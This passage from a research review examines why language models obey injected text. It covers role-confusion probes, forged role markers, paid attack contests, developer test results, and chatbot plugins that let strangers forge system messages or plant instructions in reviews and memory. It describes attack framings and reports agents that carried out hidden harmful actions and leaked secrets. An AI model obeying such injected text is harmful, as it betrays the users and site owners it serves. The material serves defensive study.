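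One way to help a model distinguish the system message from the user message is to leave a gap between their position IDs. If the system message ends at position 8, the user message would normally start at 9. With a gap of 512, it starts at 521, and the order within each message stays the same. The position IDs then mark each user token's role in a way the user can't change by rewording. Architectures that mark each token's source apply the same idea more directly.

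The gap's effect varied by attack. With the basic training data, it nearly doubled Llama's resistance to one set of extraction attacks, barely helped against forced access, and made the model slightly worse at resisting requests for a summary. Gemma 2 9B improved from 70% to 92% on the game's extraction attacks and from 37% to 50% on forced access. The gap also reduced the damage from inserted sentences in both models, and lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary passwords by only a point or two. For Llama, the swapped examples did more than the gap against three of the four attacks, though Wang and colleagues may be right that adding training examples for each shortcut leads to an endless cycle of patches. The experiments covered only two small models and no tool outputs.

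### Measuring the role that a model assigns to text

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to predict some property of the token. If the probe predicts the property well on new text, the activations contain information about it in an easily readable form.

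Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's role from the model's activations. For training data, they put each of 250 passages of web text inside all five role tags: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so a probe could only learn how the tag changed the activations. With ordinary conversations, a probe could have scored well by detecting questions and ignoring the tags, because user messages usually look like questions or requests. They also added filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal the role.

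The probe gives each token a probability for each role, which Ye and colleagues call "Userness", "Toolness", "Systemness" and so on. They tried it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's private reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role. It scored 83% when they deleted all the tags and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe was responding to the way the text sounded, even though it had been trained only to detect tags.

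They then put the user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. This mimics a typical indirect injection, where text that sounds like a user wrote it arrives from a tool.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
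| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness dropped by only 3 to 12 points inside tool tags, to between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have dropped to nearly zero if the tags determined the role. Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent being tagged as a role and sounding like that role as the same thing, so text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority. They call this theory role confusion.

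The probes more firmly support a weaker claim, that style moves the activations in the same direction as the tag does, and moves them further. A model could still keep a separate record of the tag that these probes don't read, and Ye and colleagues qualify "same" as meaning overlapping projections. The probes also assume that roles correspond to straight directions in the activations, and the four models have only about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) add in their plain-language account of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well. They used that model for most of their detailed experiments, so other models may give less clear results.

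### Whether role confusion predicts successful attacks

If the probes measure something the model acts on, their scores should predict which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues first tested attacks that place a harmful request in a user message alongside text imitating a model's private reasoning. Models normally act on their own conclusions without rechecking them. When another model rewrote each imitation in ordinary prose but kept the argument the same, the average attack success rate across six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%.

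Rewriting the imitations also lowered their probe scores. In gpt-oss-20b, the average score for the reasoning role was 79% for the original imitations and 29% for the rewritten versions, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. Imitations with absurd arguments worked almost as well as those with plausible ones, at 60% and 63%. This suggests that the model mistook the imitations for its own reasoning, since it would probably have rejected an absurd argument that it recognised as someone else's.

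The second test used an agent, again built on gpt-oss-20b, that had to summarise a web page. The page contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. Ye and colleagues surrounded the same command with 212 different framings, some of which suggested that the user had written it. They measured the Userness of the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

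The command's wording can't explain this difference, but a framing that makes a command look like a user's message could also affect the result in other ways, such as by making the command stand out from the rest of the page. Ye and colleagues partly address this with a regression that controls for the role each framing claimed. By their estimate, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601). But the claimed role still predicted success after they accounted for Userness, so the score doesn't capture everything that made the attacks work. They also changed only the text, never the activations directly, so they can't tell whether high Userness causes obedience or just accompanies it.

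Role scores work less well as a general attack detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) retrained similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model and used Systemness to detect attacks. In these exploratory tests, the probes had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Position and the system role

For the system role, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start scored close to 100% for Systemness, while the real system message scored about 5%. Even when the system message came first, its Systemness fell quickly with each token. This matches the second shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, and it could explain why long system messages lose influence.

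Behavioural evidence fits this account less well. Laddha and colleagues found that gpt-oss models followed a policy much more often when it was a real developer message than when it was a labelled user message. The policy came after the competing instruction in both cases, so a late tag did have an effect. One possible reason is that gpt-oss has separate system and developer roles, and the probes covered only the system role. Ye and colleagues tested Systemness on only one model, and they warn that training on system messages varies a lot between models.

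They tested whether the scores predict ordinary overrides, in which the model follows the user's instruction instead of the system's, on 160 conflicts built from the prompts in *Control Illusion*. The ratio of Systemness to Userness achieved an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. The role scores therefore help predict which instruction the model will follow, but they leave much of the outcome unexplained.

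### Content cues and structure cues

Edelman and colleagues agree that models often get sources wrong but think style is only part of the reason. They distinguish content cues, such as a passage's tone and subject, from structure cues, such as formatting that seems to show where a message begins and who sent it. They say Ye and colleagues think models use style alone, which is a little unfair, since Ye and colleagues also found that a passage's position and plain statements about who wrote it had an effect.

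To compare the cues, the researchers gave each model a conversation, chose a short snippet and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. In the content test, they merged several real messages from different roles into one message, without any fake markers. In the structure test, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of its sender, and added fake markers.

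Models differed in which cue misled them. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the content test but failed the structure test, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. There was no instruction to obey, so these errors show that the models misidentified the source. But the results varied with how the researchers worded the question, and the source a model names may differ from the one it relies on when it acts.

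In the agent tests, Edelman and colleagues combined both cues to imitate a user. On the AgentDojo tasks, six closed models obeyed imitated user messages from 63% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 104% (Claude Opus 5) as often as real ones, and four of the six were above 90%. Opus 5's excess over 100% is within the margin of error. In their other test, which drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool, the imitation succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five models and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

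The ratios rest on a generous assumption, that the attacker could put any characters in a tool's output. AgentDojo normally converts tool outputs to YAML, a format that rewrites some characters and so disrupts fake markers. An ordinary choice of data format can decide whether the attack works. With YAML restored, GPT-5.4 still obeyed the imitation 86.6% as often as the real user, but the researchers couldn't get the attack to work on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and with quotation marks and line breaks rewritten, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

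The ratios also compare imitated messages with real ones, not with the same request in plain wording, so they don't measure how much of the obedience came from the imitation.

### Why training doesn't remove the wrong rules

A correct rule for finding a message's source exists, since only the chat template can insert genuine markers. Edelman and colleagues explain why models may not learn it by constructing a small network with two layers that can follow either a safe rule or an unsafe one. To decide who sent the previous message, the network gives every earlier token j a score and reads the role mainly from the token with the highest score:

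score(j) = κj + β(n_j + s_j + ηf_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The values s_j and f_j show whether a genuine or a fake marker, respectively, comes just before it. The constant κ gives recent tokens more weight, and β sets how much the other terms count. The important number is η, which sets how much fake markers count. At 0 they have no effect, and at 1 they count as much as genuine ones.

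In a conversation without fake markers, f_j is 0 everywhere, so η doesn't affect the output. A network with η = 1 gets every such conversation right, so no amount of training on these conversations will correct it.

The researchers then trained small networks to see which rules they would learn. In the artificial conversations, each role had its own typical mix of tokens, so both the content and the markers revealed the sender. Most of the early training data had no markers. After further training on conversations with genuine markers, the networks almost always identified the sender correctly in ordinary conversations. However, they relied on content, so misleading content caused errors while fake markers alone did not.

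Next, the researchers trained the networks to resist misleading content. The training succeeded, but the networks now relied on structure, and fake markers that had previously failed now worked on them. An attack that combined both cues worked before and after the extra training.

Edelman and colleagues repeated part of this on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, by fine-tuning one copy against misleading content and another against fake markers. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the source when tested on attacks that were not in its training data.

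| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake versions of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other fake markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but almost none of this resistance carried over to the other kind. The original Qwen model was already vulnerable to both, so this experiment doesn't confirm that fixing one weakness creates the other, which is what happened in the small networks. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eventually close these particular gaps with more training data, but they expect such fixes to be brittle.

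Ye and colleagues report something similar in commercial models. The newest closed models mostly resist imitations of their private reasoning, but apparently only because the style doesn't match their own, so a better imitation might still work.

### A detector for imitated messages

The software that runs a model has a record of every message's true role. If it could also read the role the model had assigned to the text, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differed. Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of an earlier message to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B and asking whether the user had sent it. Both models made mistakes about tool results in all 1,000 conversations with an attack and in none of the 1,000 without one.

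In a broader set of tests, the models misattributed a passage only when it came from an attack that had succeeded against them. This is some of the best evidence that imitation works by changing the apparent source, because a model that had identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway should have been able to name it. However, asking a model to name the source is a slow defence and easy to evade. When the attacker added a line telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, the share of attacks caught fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

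Edelman and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict whether each token came from a tool. They trained it on whole conversations made of random tokens, so that content gave no clue to the role, and flagged a tool result if any token in it looked too much like user or assistant text. The probe caught more than 99% of successful imitations on both models with no false alarms, and the added line didn't affect it. It outperformed classifiers trained on real attacks and, for each model, the best of more than 100 probes built by the method of Ye and colleagues.

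The probe worked against attacks that used misleading content alone, even though its training data contained no meaningful content. This supports Ye and colleagues' finding that style and tags affect the activations in similar ways.

The results are promising but come from favourable conditions. The probe raised no false alarms in about 2,150 clean runs, but the true rate could still be around one in 700, which could be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of web pages. The added line was aimed at the questioning method, and nobody tried to design an attack against the probe itself. A business that rents a model usually can't read its activations, so the model's provider would have to run the probe. The probe also can't detect an injected instruction that doesn't imitate anyone.

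### Models that know the source and still obey

Misperceiving who wrote the text can't explain every failure, because models often obey users who openly contradict the system message without impersonating anyone. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) looked for the cause in the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. They sorted failures into three kinds: the reasoning misses or misstates an instruction, it includes the right instructions but is wrong about which one applies, or it reaches the right decision but the final answer doesn't follow it.

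Researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts from *IHEval*, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user's contradictory request. With no exchanges, Qwen failed on formatting rules mostly because it chose the wrong instruction. With more exchanges, more of its failures occurred because its reasoning no longer mentioned the system's instruction. Sonnet 4.6 failed the safety tests mostly at the last stage, when its answer had to follow the instruction it had chosen. In one such failure, a model noted that its answer must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code while paraphrasing its instructions.

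These categories don't match perception and obedience exactly, because Kariyappa and Suh's wrong-decision category includes both cases where the model mistook an instruction's source and cases where it identified the source correctly but misapplied the order of authority. They also treat the written reasoning as fallible evidence, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

A simpler test gives clearer evidence. The system message told Gemma to reply only in English, and the user asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange and never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, Gemma almost always answered correctly. It could still identify the rule and its priority, although the question may have helped it detect a conflict it would otherwise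 have missed.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, both using the same model. One checks the input for conflicts while the model writes its answer and, if it finds any, restarts the answer with a warning. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Reviewing drafts cut failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It also raised the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input check.

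Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. The input check reduced their success by 56% for Gemma and 45% for GPT-5.3. But the check had detected a conflict and warned the model in almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, which makes those successes hard to explain as failures of perception.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured whether the system role gives an instruction extra authority. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing in JSON or in plain prose. For each pair, they measured how often a model followed one instruction when it was in the system message and the other was in the user message, and compared this with how often it followed the same instruction when both were in one user message. The system role raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and lowered it by 29 for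 Llama 3.1 8B. A model that couldn't tell the messages apart should have shown almost no difference. Llama therefore responds to the division into messages, but the system role makes it less likely to follow an instruction, perhaps because it favours the latest message, as Qwen 3 did in the tests by Laddha and colleagues.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The best probe predicted which instruction Llama would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type of conflict and the style of the wording. This is weak evidence that Llama tracks the source of each instruction, because the probe predicts the outcome, and a model that is about to write JSON must represent that choice somewhere. When the researchers trained similar probes for Qwen2.5-7B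 on one category of conflict and tested them on another, average accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Qwen therefore doesn't seem to have a single internal signal for following the system message.

They also changed the activations directly, which Ye and colleagues had not done. Adding a fixed set of numbers to one of Llama's layers raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% on four types of conflict. Some of the answers counted as compliant without really following the rule. For example, one response avoided the past tense by switching to the future, which the scoring program counted as the present.

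The most effective numbers were an average of four probes, one for each type of conflict. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 15.6%. A probe can therefore read activations accurately without showing what controls the model's behaviour. The same caution applies to Userness until someone changes it inside a model, without changing the text, and checks whether obedience also changes.

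## Attack contests, developers' tests and deployed systems

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in the experiments so far, often from a fixed set of templates. People who are paid for each successful attack search much harder for one that works. Security companies now run public contests that pay this way, and AI developers publish results from their own tests, some of which allow hundreds of attempts at the same task. Studies of deployed software add information on exposure, meaning who can write to each part of the prompt.

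This evidence is worse than a controlled experiment for comparing one part of a prompt with another. An attacker who types into a chat window usually has a different goal from one who hides text in a web page. The two may also attack different models, make different numbers of attempts or be judged by different definitions of success. Any of these differences can produce a difference in success rates.

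### Contests that pay attackers

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could get AI agents to break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest. Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, each with its own tools and policies. Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by planting text in data that the agent would read.

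| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a goal that its rules excluded | 7.0% | – |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks overall, and more than three times as often in every category that had both kinds. One category has no figure for indirect attacks, but this does not explain the gap, since leaving that category out would lower the direct average and widen the gap. The rates are per session, and a session apparently contained several attempts, because only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 out of 1.8 million).

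We can't conclude from this that models resist users five times better than they resist tool outputs, because the direct and indirect attacks asked for different things. In one direct scenario, the attacker was a patient who had to get a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, which the system message expressly prohibited. In one of the paper's indirect examples, a log entry gets an agent to change file permissions across a whole system, which a real administrator might ask for. A model could refuse to reveal the records and still change the permissions, without giving tool output any more authority than the user. The gap between the two sets of tests by McCauley and colleagues is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

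Participants chose their own targets, so effort also differed between targets. The prizes rewarded speed and the number of successes, which gave people a reason to repeat methods that were already working. A method that suited one indirect scenario could therefore raise the average for all indirect scenarios.

Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. One of the most common methods was to imitate a system message inside text with less authority, and versions of it worked on all the models. Other participants imitated a model's private reasoning. Ye et al. and Edelman et al. later studied how the same kinds of imitation affect models internally.

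### A contest for indirect attacks only

Gray Swan later ran a contest in which every attack arrived in outside content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The later contest's 3.2% counts attempts instead of sessions and uses a stricter definition of success, so the drop from 27.1% in the earlier contest is not a sign of progress. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that showed no trace of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 left under a quarter of its harmful actions unmentioned, which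 implies that it took them in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

Attackers in the contest had one big advantage over real attackers, because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adjust the attack to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

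The contest had three settings, and the attacker's text went somewhere different in each.

| Setting | Scenarios | Where the attacker's text went | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Fields in tool results, such as messages and reviews | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Sidebars, adverts and similar places on simulated web pages | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes | 2.51% |

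The reported confidence intervals are less than 0.4 points wide because there were so many attempts, but they don't account for the small number of scenarios. Eight computer-use scenarios are too few to represent computer use in general, and a different eight could easily have changed the ranking. The computer-use figure also excludes three models because they could not process images.

The order also varies between models. Dziemian and colleagues name Opus 4.5 as the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting, with 0.6% for tool use and 1.1% for computer use. But their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro show a larger reversal, with 8.9% for tool use and 16.2% for computer use. A developer who picked the safest setting from the averages would choose wrongly for some models.

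Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and the success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. One template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, which led models to treat the attacker's text as if it had the authority of a system message. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

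Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a new three-week bug bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy.

Less determined attackers do much worse. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded student essays and research papers containing a request for full marks. Researchers have used the same trick on real peer reviewers who rely on AI. The requests in the trials were plain text, a sentence or a paragraph long, and nobody refined them in response to the models' behaviour. They raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points when the grader was Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, compared with nearly 20 points for the older GPT-4o mini.

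These requests barely affected Opus 4.5, but contestants attacked it successfully in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of their contest. The tasks were different, but the contestants' greater effort very probably explains much of the difference in results. A developer who tests a prompt with a few obvious injections and sees no effect has therefore learned little about what a paid attacker could do.

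The grading trials add to the contradictory evidence on position. Gemini 3 Pro scored longer papers more than 10 points higher when a paragraph-long request came at the beginning or in the middle, but one at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini reacted most to requests at the end.

### Developers' results by channel

AI developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic divides its injection tests by channel, with separate sections on coding, computer use and browser use, and also runs a live bug bounty across several channels. The table combines results from cards published between February and July 2026. The Gray Swan test covers a mix of settings.

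| Model | Channel | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding test, but in a computer-use test their success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Extra safeguards around the model lowered that rate only to 57.1%. A company using the model for both jobs could therefore face very different risks in each.

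The number of attempts matters almost as much as the channel. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79) and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been easy to attack and others extremely hard. A business whose task resembles the easy scenarios would be in much more danger than the average success rate indicates.

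Comparisons between cards are less reliable. Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 with the same number of attempts. It may be more vulnerable, but Anthropic may equally have made its attackers stronger since testing Opus 4.6. Only the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 comes from a single card.

Opus 5 has the best results. Anthropic says the model's biggest safety gains over Opus 4.8 for agents were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser test scenarios, though the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3%. The tests also covered only the attacks that Anthropic tried, and the forged user messages of Edelman and colleagues worked on Opus 5.

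OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 compares attacks typed by users with attacks from outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for injections in chat and a higher one for those that arrive through tools and external content. The difference is in the same direction as in the 2025 contest. Both comparisons have the same weakness, which is that chat attacks and tool attacks usually have different goals, so neither shows that the message role caused the difference.

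Newer models are already in use, including those announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). The figures above should not be taken as results for those models.

### Chatbots that let visitors forge the conversation

Contests and system cards assume that the attacker can already write to part of the prompt. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) investigated how often real websites give strangers this access. They studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without much technical knowledge. Each plugin sends visitors' messages to a commercial model, together with the owner's system message and text from the site.

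An August 2024 archive of the web contained 10,417 sites with one of these plugins, and an April 2025 archive contained 17,474. The researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125.

Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites in the 2024 archive, let visitors rewrite the conversation. Software usually has to send a model the earlier messages along with each new one. These plugins kept that history in the visitor's browser and did not check whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could therefore invent earlier replies from the assistant and, in seven of the eight plugins, add system messages.

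This is worse than imitating a system message inside ordinary text. The plugin passes the forged message to the model with a genuine system tag, so even a model that read every tag correctly and always followed the order of authority would obey the attacker. Training a model to recognise fake tags doesn't help, because the tag is genuine. Kaya and colleagues also point out that developers train models on the assumption that attackers are confined to the low-authority roles, which leaves the models unprepared for an attack under the system tag.

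The researchers tried the method on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin, to try to get each chatbot to reveal its system message. Asking for it worked on 1% of the sites. A forged assistant message worked on 55% and a forged system message on 56%, and one or the other worked on 73%. They didn't know what the real system messages said, so they counted a reply as a success if it read like one, and a few of the replies may have been invented.

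They then ran controlled tests with 11 models on a simulated water bottle shop. One attack tried to extract the system message, another asked for computer code, and a third tried to make the chatbot send a dangerous link to the shop's staff through a notification tool. Each attack came as a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message.

The researchers also varied the shop's real system message, using what they had found on live sites. The weak version told the model to act as a sales agent and set no strict limits. Of the chatbots whose system messages the researchers obtained, 36% used this type. The hardened version, of a type used by 33%, prohibited tasks unrelated to the model's job. A third version added an explicit ban on coding.

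Anthropic's and Google's models did not accept a second system message, so the table covers only the five OpenAI models. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Attack and system message | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract system message: weak | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Extract system message: hardened | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Extract system message: hardened, coding ban | 60% | 32% | 0% |
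| Get code: weak | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Get code: hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Get code: hardened, coding ban | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse notification tool: weak | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse notification tool: hardened | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Misuse notification tool: hardened, coding ban | 60% | 36% | 2% |

In every row, the forged system message worked best and the user message worst. The OpenAI models therefore did respond to message roles, and the plugins' flaw let attackers use this against the website owners. Some of the difference could come from the layout of the messages, however. When the attacker's instructions were in a system or assistant message, a separate short user message followed to trigger them, whereas in the user condition a single message contained both.

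Kaya and colleagues report that unauthorised tasks such as coding succeed in 25% to 100% of cases when a plugin breaks the role boundaries, compared with 0% to 25% when it keeps them. Their averages fit this summary only loosely. Depending on the shop's system message, the coding attack succeeded in 24% to 98% of runs when sent as a forged system message, 15% to 59% as a forged assistant message and 0% to 10% as a user message. The last two ranges cover all 11 models. The researchers give the highest average for user messages as about 20% in their text but 10% in their table. Nearly all of that 10% comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

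### What hardened system messages stopped

A stricter system message worked well against the request for code. On the OpenAI models, forged system messages succeeded 98% of the time against the shop's weak system message, 62% against the hardened one, and 24% when the shop explicitly banned coding. The ban also stopped every request for code sent as a user message, on all 11 models.

Hardening the system message did nothing against misuse of the notification tool. The hardened message instructed the chatbot to stay within its job, but sending notifications was part of that job, so the attacker only had to change the recipient and the content. The success rate of forged system messages rose from 30% to 60% as the system message became stricter, though with only five models this may not be a general pattern.

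Keeping the role boundaries intact didn't always prevent tool misuse either. With an ordinary user message, the attack succeeded in every run on the three Gemini models and in 33% to 40% of runs on the three Claude models. Nearly all the successes on Claude models were on Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date. But the forging flaw is in the plugins, so a newer model wouldn't remove it.

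When the researchers had a language model rewrite the tool's own instructions to include rules such as using only the approved channel and topics, attack success fell by 40% to 75%. A rule in one functional part of the prompt therefore did not automatically protect another, even though the most popular plugin puts the tool instructions in the same system message as everything else.

The company behind that plugin fixed the flaw within about two months of hearing from the researchers by keeping the conversation on its own servers. It also adopted stricter default system messages that ban coding. Another company said some customers relied on being able to change messages, and its only change was to log a warning when it detected a forgery.

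### Product reviews in the system message

Fifteen of the 17 plugins could also collect text from the owner's website automatically, and none of the 15 separated the owner's text from text written by strangers. They stored product descriptions and customer reviews together, for example. When a visitor asked about a product, the plugin retrieved both and added them to the prompt.

The choice of message role made this worse. Seven plugins inserted the retrieved text with a system tag, four with an assistant tag, three with a user tag and only one with a tool tag. On a site using one of the seven, anyone who posted a review could get text into the part of the prompt with the most authority without forging anything.

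To find out how many sites were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. They asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about specific customers' complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. The true number is probably higher, since they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

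The researchers ran the test in their simulated shop and planted nothing on real sites. They added a comment that told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. An innocent customer then asked about the product. The table gives average success rates over the 11 models, except in the row for a separate system message, which covers only the five OpenAI models.

| Where the plugin put the retrieved text | Weak system message | Hardened | Hardened, text inside labelled tags |
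|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the system message | 41% | 35% | 30% |
| Separate system message | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| Separate user message | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Separate assistant message | 15% | 10% | 21% |
| Tool result | 13% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role was the safest in two of the three columns and close to the safest in the other. This appears to contradict Gros and Gleave's mock-tool results, but the attacks differed. Many of the successful attacks on their maths task made false claims, whereas the planted comment gave an order. Their attackers also searched for the best text in each layout, while Kaya and colleagues tested five wordings on some of the models and used the most effective one throughout.

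The averages do not show how sharply the models differed when the text went at the end of the system message. With the weak system message, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted comment in all ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did in nine. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and four others never did. The researchers suggest that more capable models are better at following whatever the system message contains, including a stranger's comment.

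A planted review can keep affecting the chatbot's answers until somebody deletes it from the chatbot's store, and 13 of the 15 plugins did not show owners which text the chatbot had retrieved. The researchers told the developers of the two most popular plugins about the problem, but neither had acted by publication.

The number of successful attacks depends on both exposure and obedience. Suppose a rival posts a malicious review wherever it can among 100 shops, and a customer asks each shop's chatbot about the product. If 13 shops are exposed and all use the weak system message, the attack would succeed on about five of them with the text at the end of the system message (13 × 0.41) and on about two with the text in a tool result (13 × 0.13). The model's obedience makes no difference to this attack at the other 87 shops. Keeping reviews out of the store would reduce the number of successful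 attacks to zero, even with a model that obeyed every review it read.

### Tool descriptions, project files and memory

Tool descriptions are another part of the prompt that the developer may not have written. Many agents use tools from outside suppliers, who normally write the descriptions that tell the model what the tools do. In the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, the chat template put these descriptions into the system or developer message. A dishonest supplier's text would therefore appear in a high-authority part of the prompt, as the reviewers' text did on some of the websites.

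Kaya and colleagues tested a different weakness. The website owner had approved the notification tool and its instructions, and the attacker overrode those instructions from another part of the prompt. Tools also greatly increase the harm an attacker can do. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots with active tools. Of these, 42 used tools the owners had built themselves, for jobs such as looking up orders.

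Coding agents read text from whoever contributes to a project. Some projects include a file of standing instructions for the agent, and an agent that trusts this file will also trust any instruction a stranger adds to it. The coding scenarios in the contest by Dziemian and colleagues were similar, because the attacker's text could be in a configuration file from a copied project. The 2.51% success rate also covers attacks in code comments and descriptions of proposed changes, so it doesn't show whether agents give configuration files more authority. A developer who works only on private code faces much less risk from the same agent than one who regularly opens strangers' projects.

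An assistant with a memory saves notes from one conversation and reads them in later ones. The *Hidden in Memory* attacks exploited this. The attacker needs access only to a document that the user will open, not directly to the memory. If the attack works, the assistant writes a false note, which can affect later conversations after the document is no longer in use. The attacks worked much better on Kimi K2.6 than on GPT-5.5.

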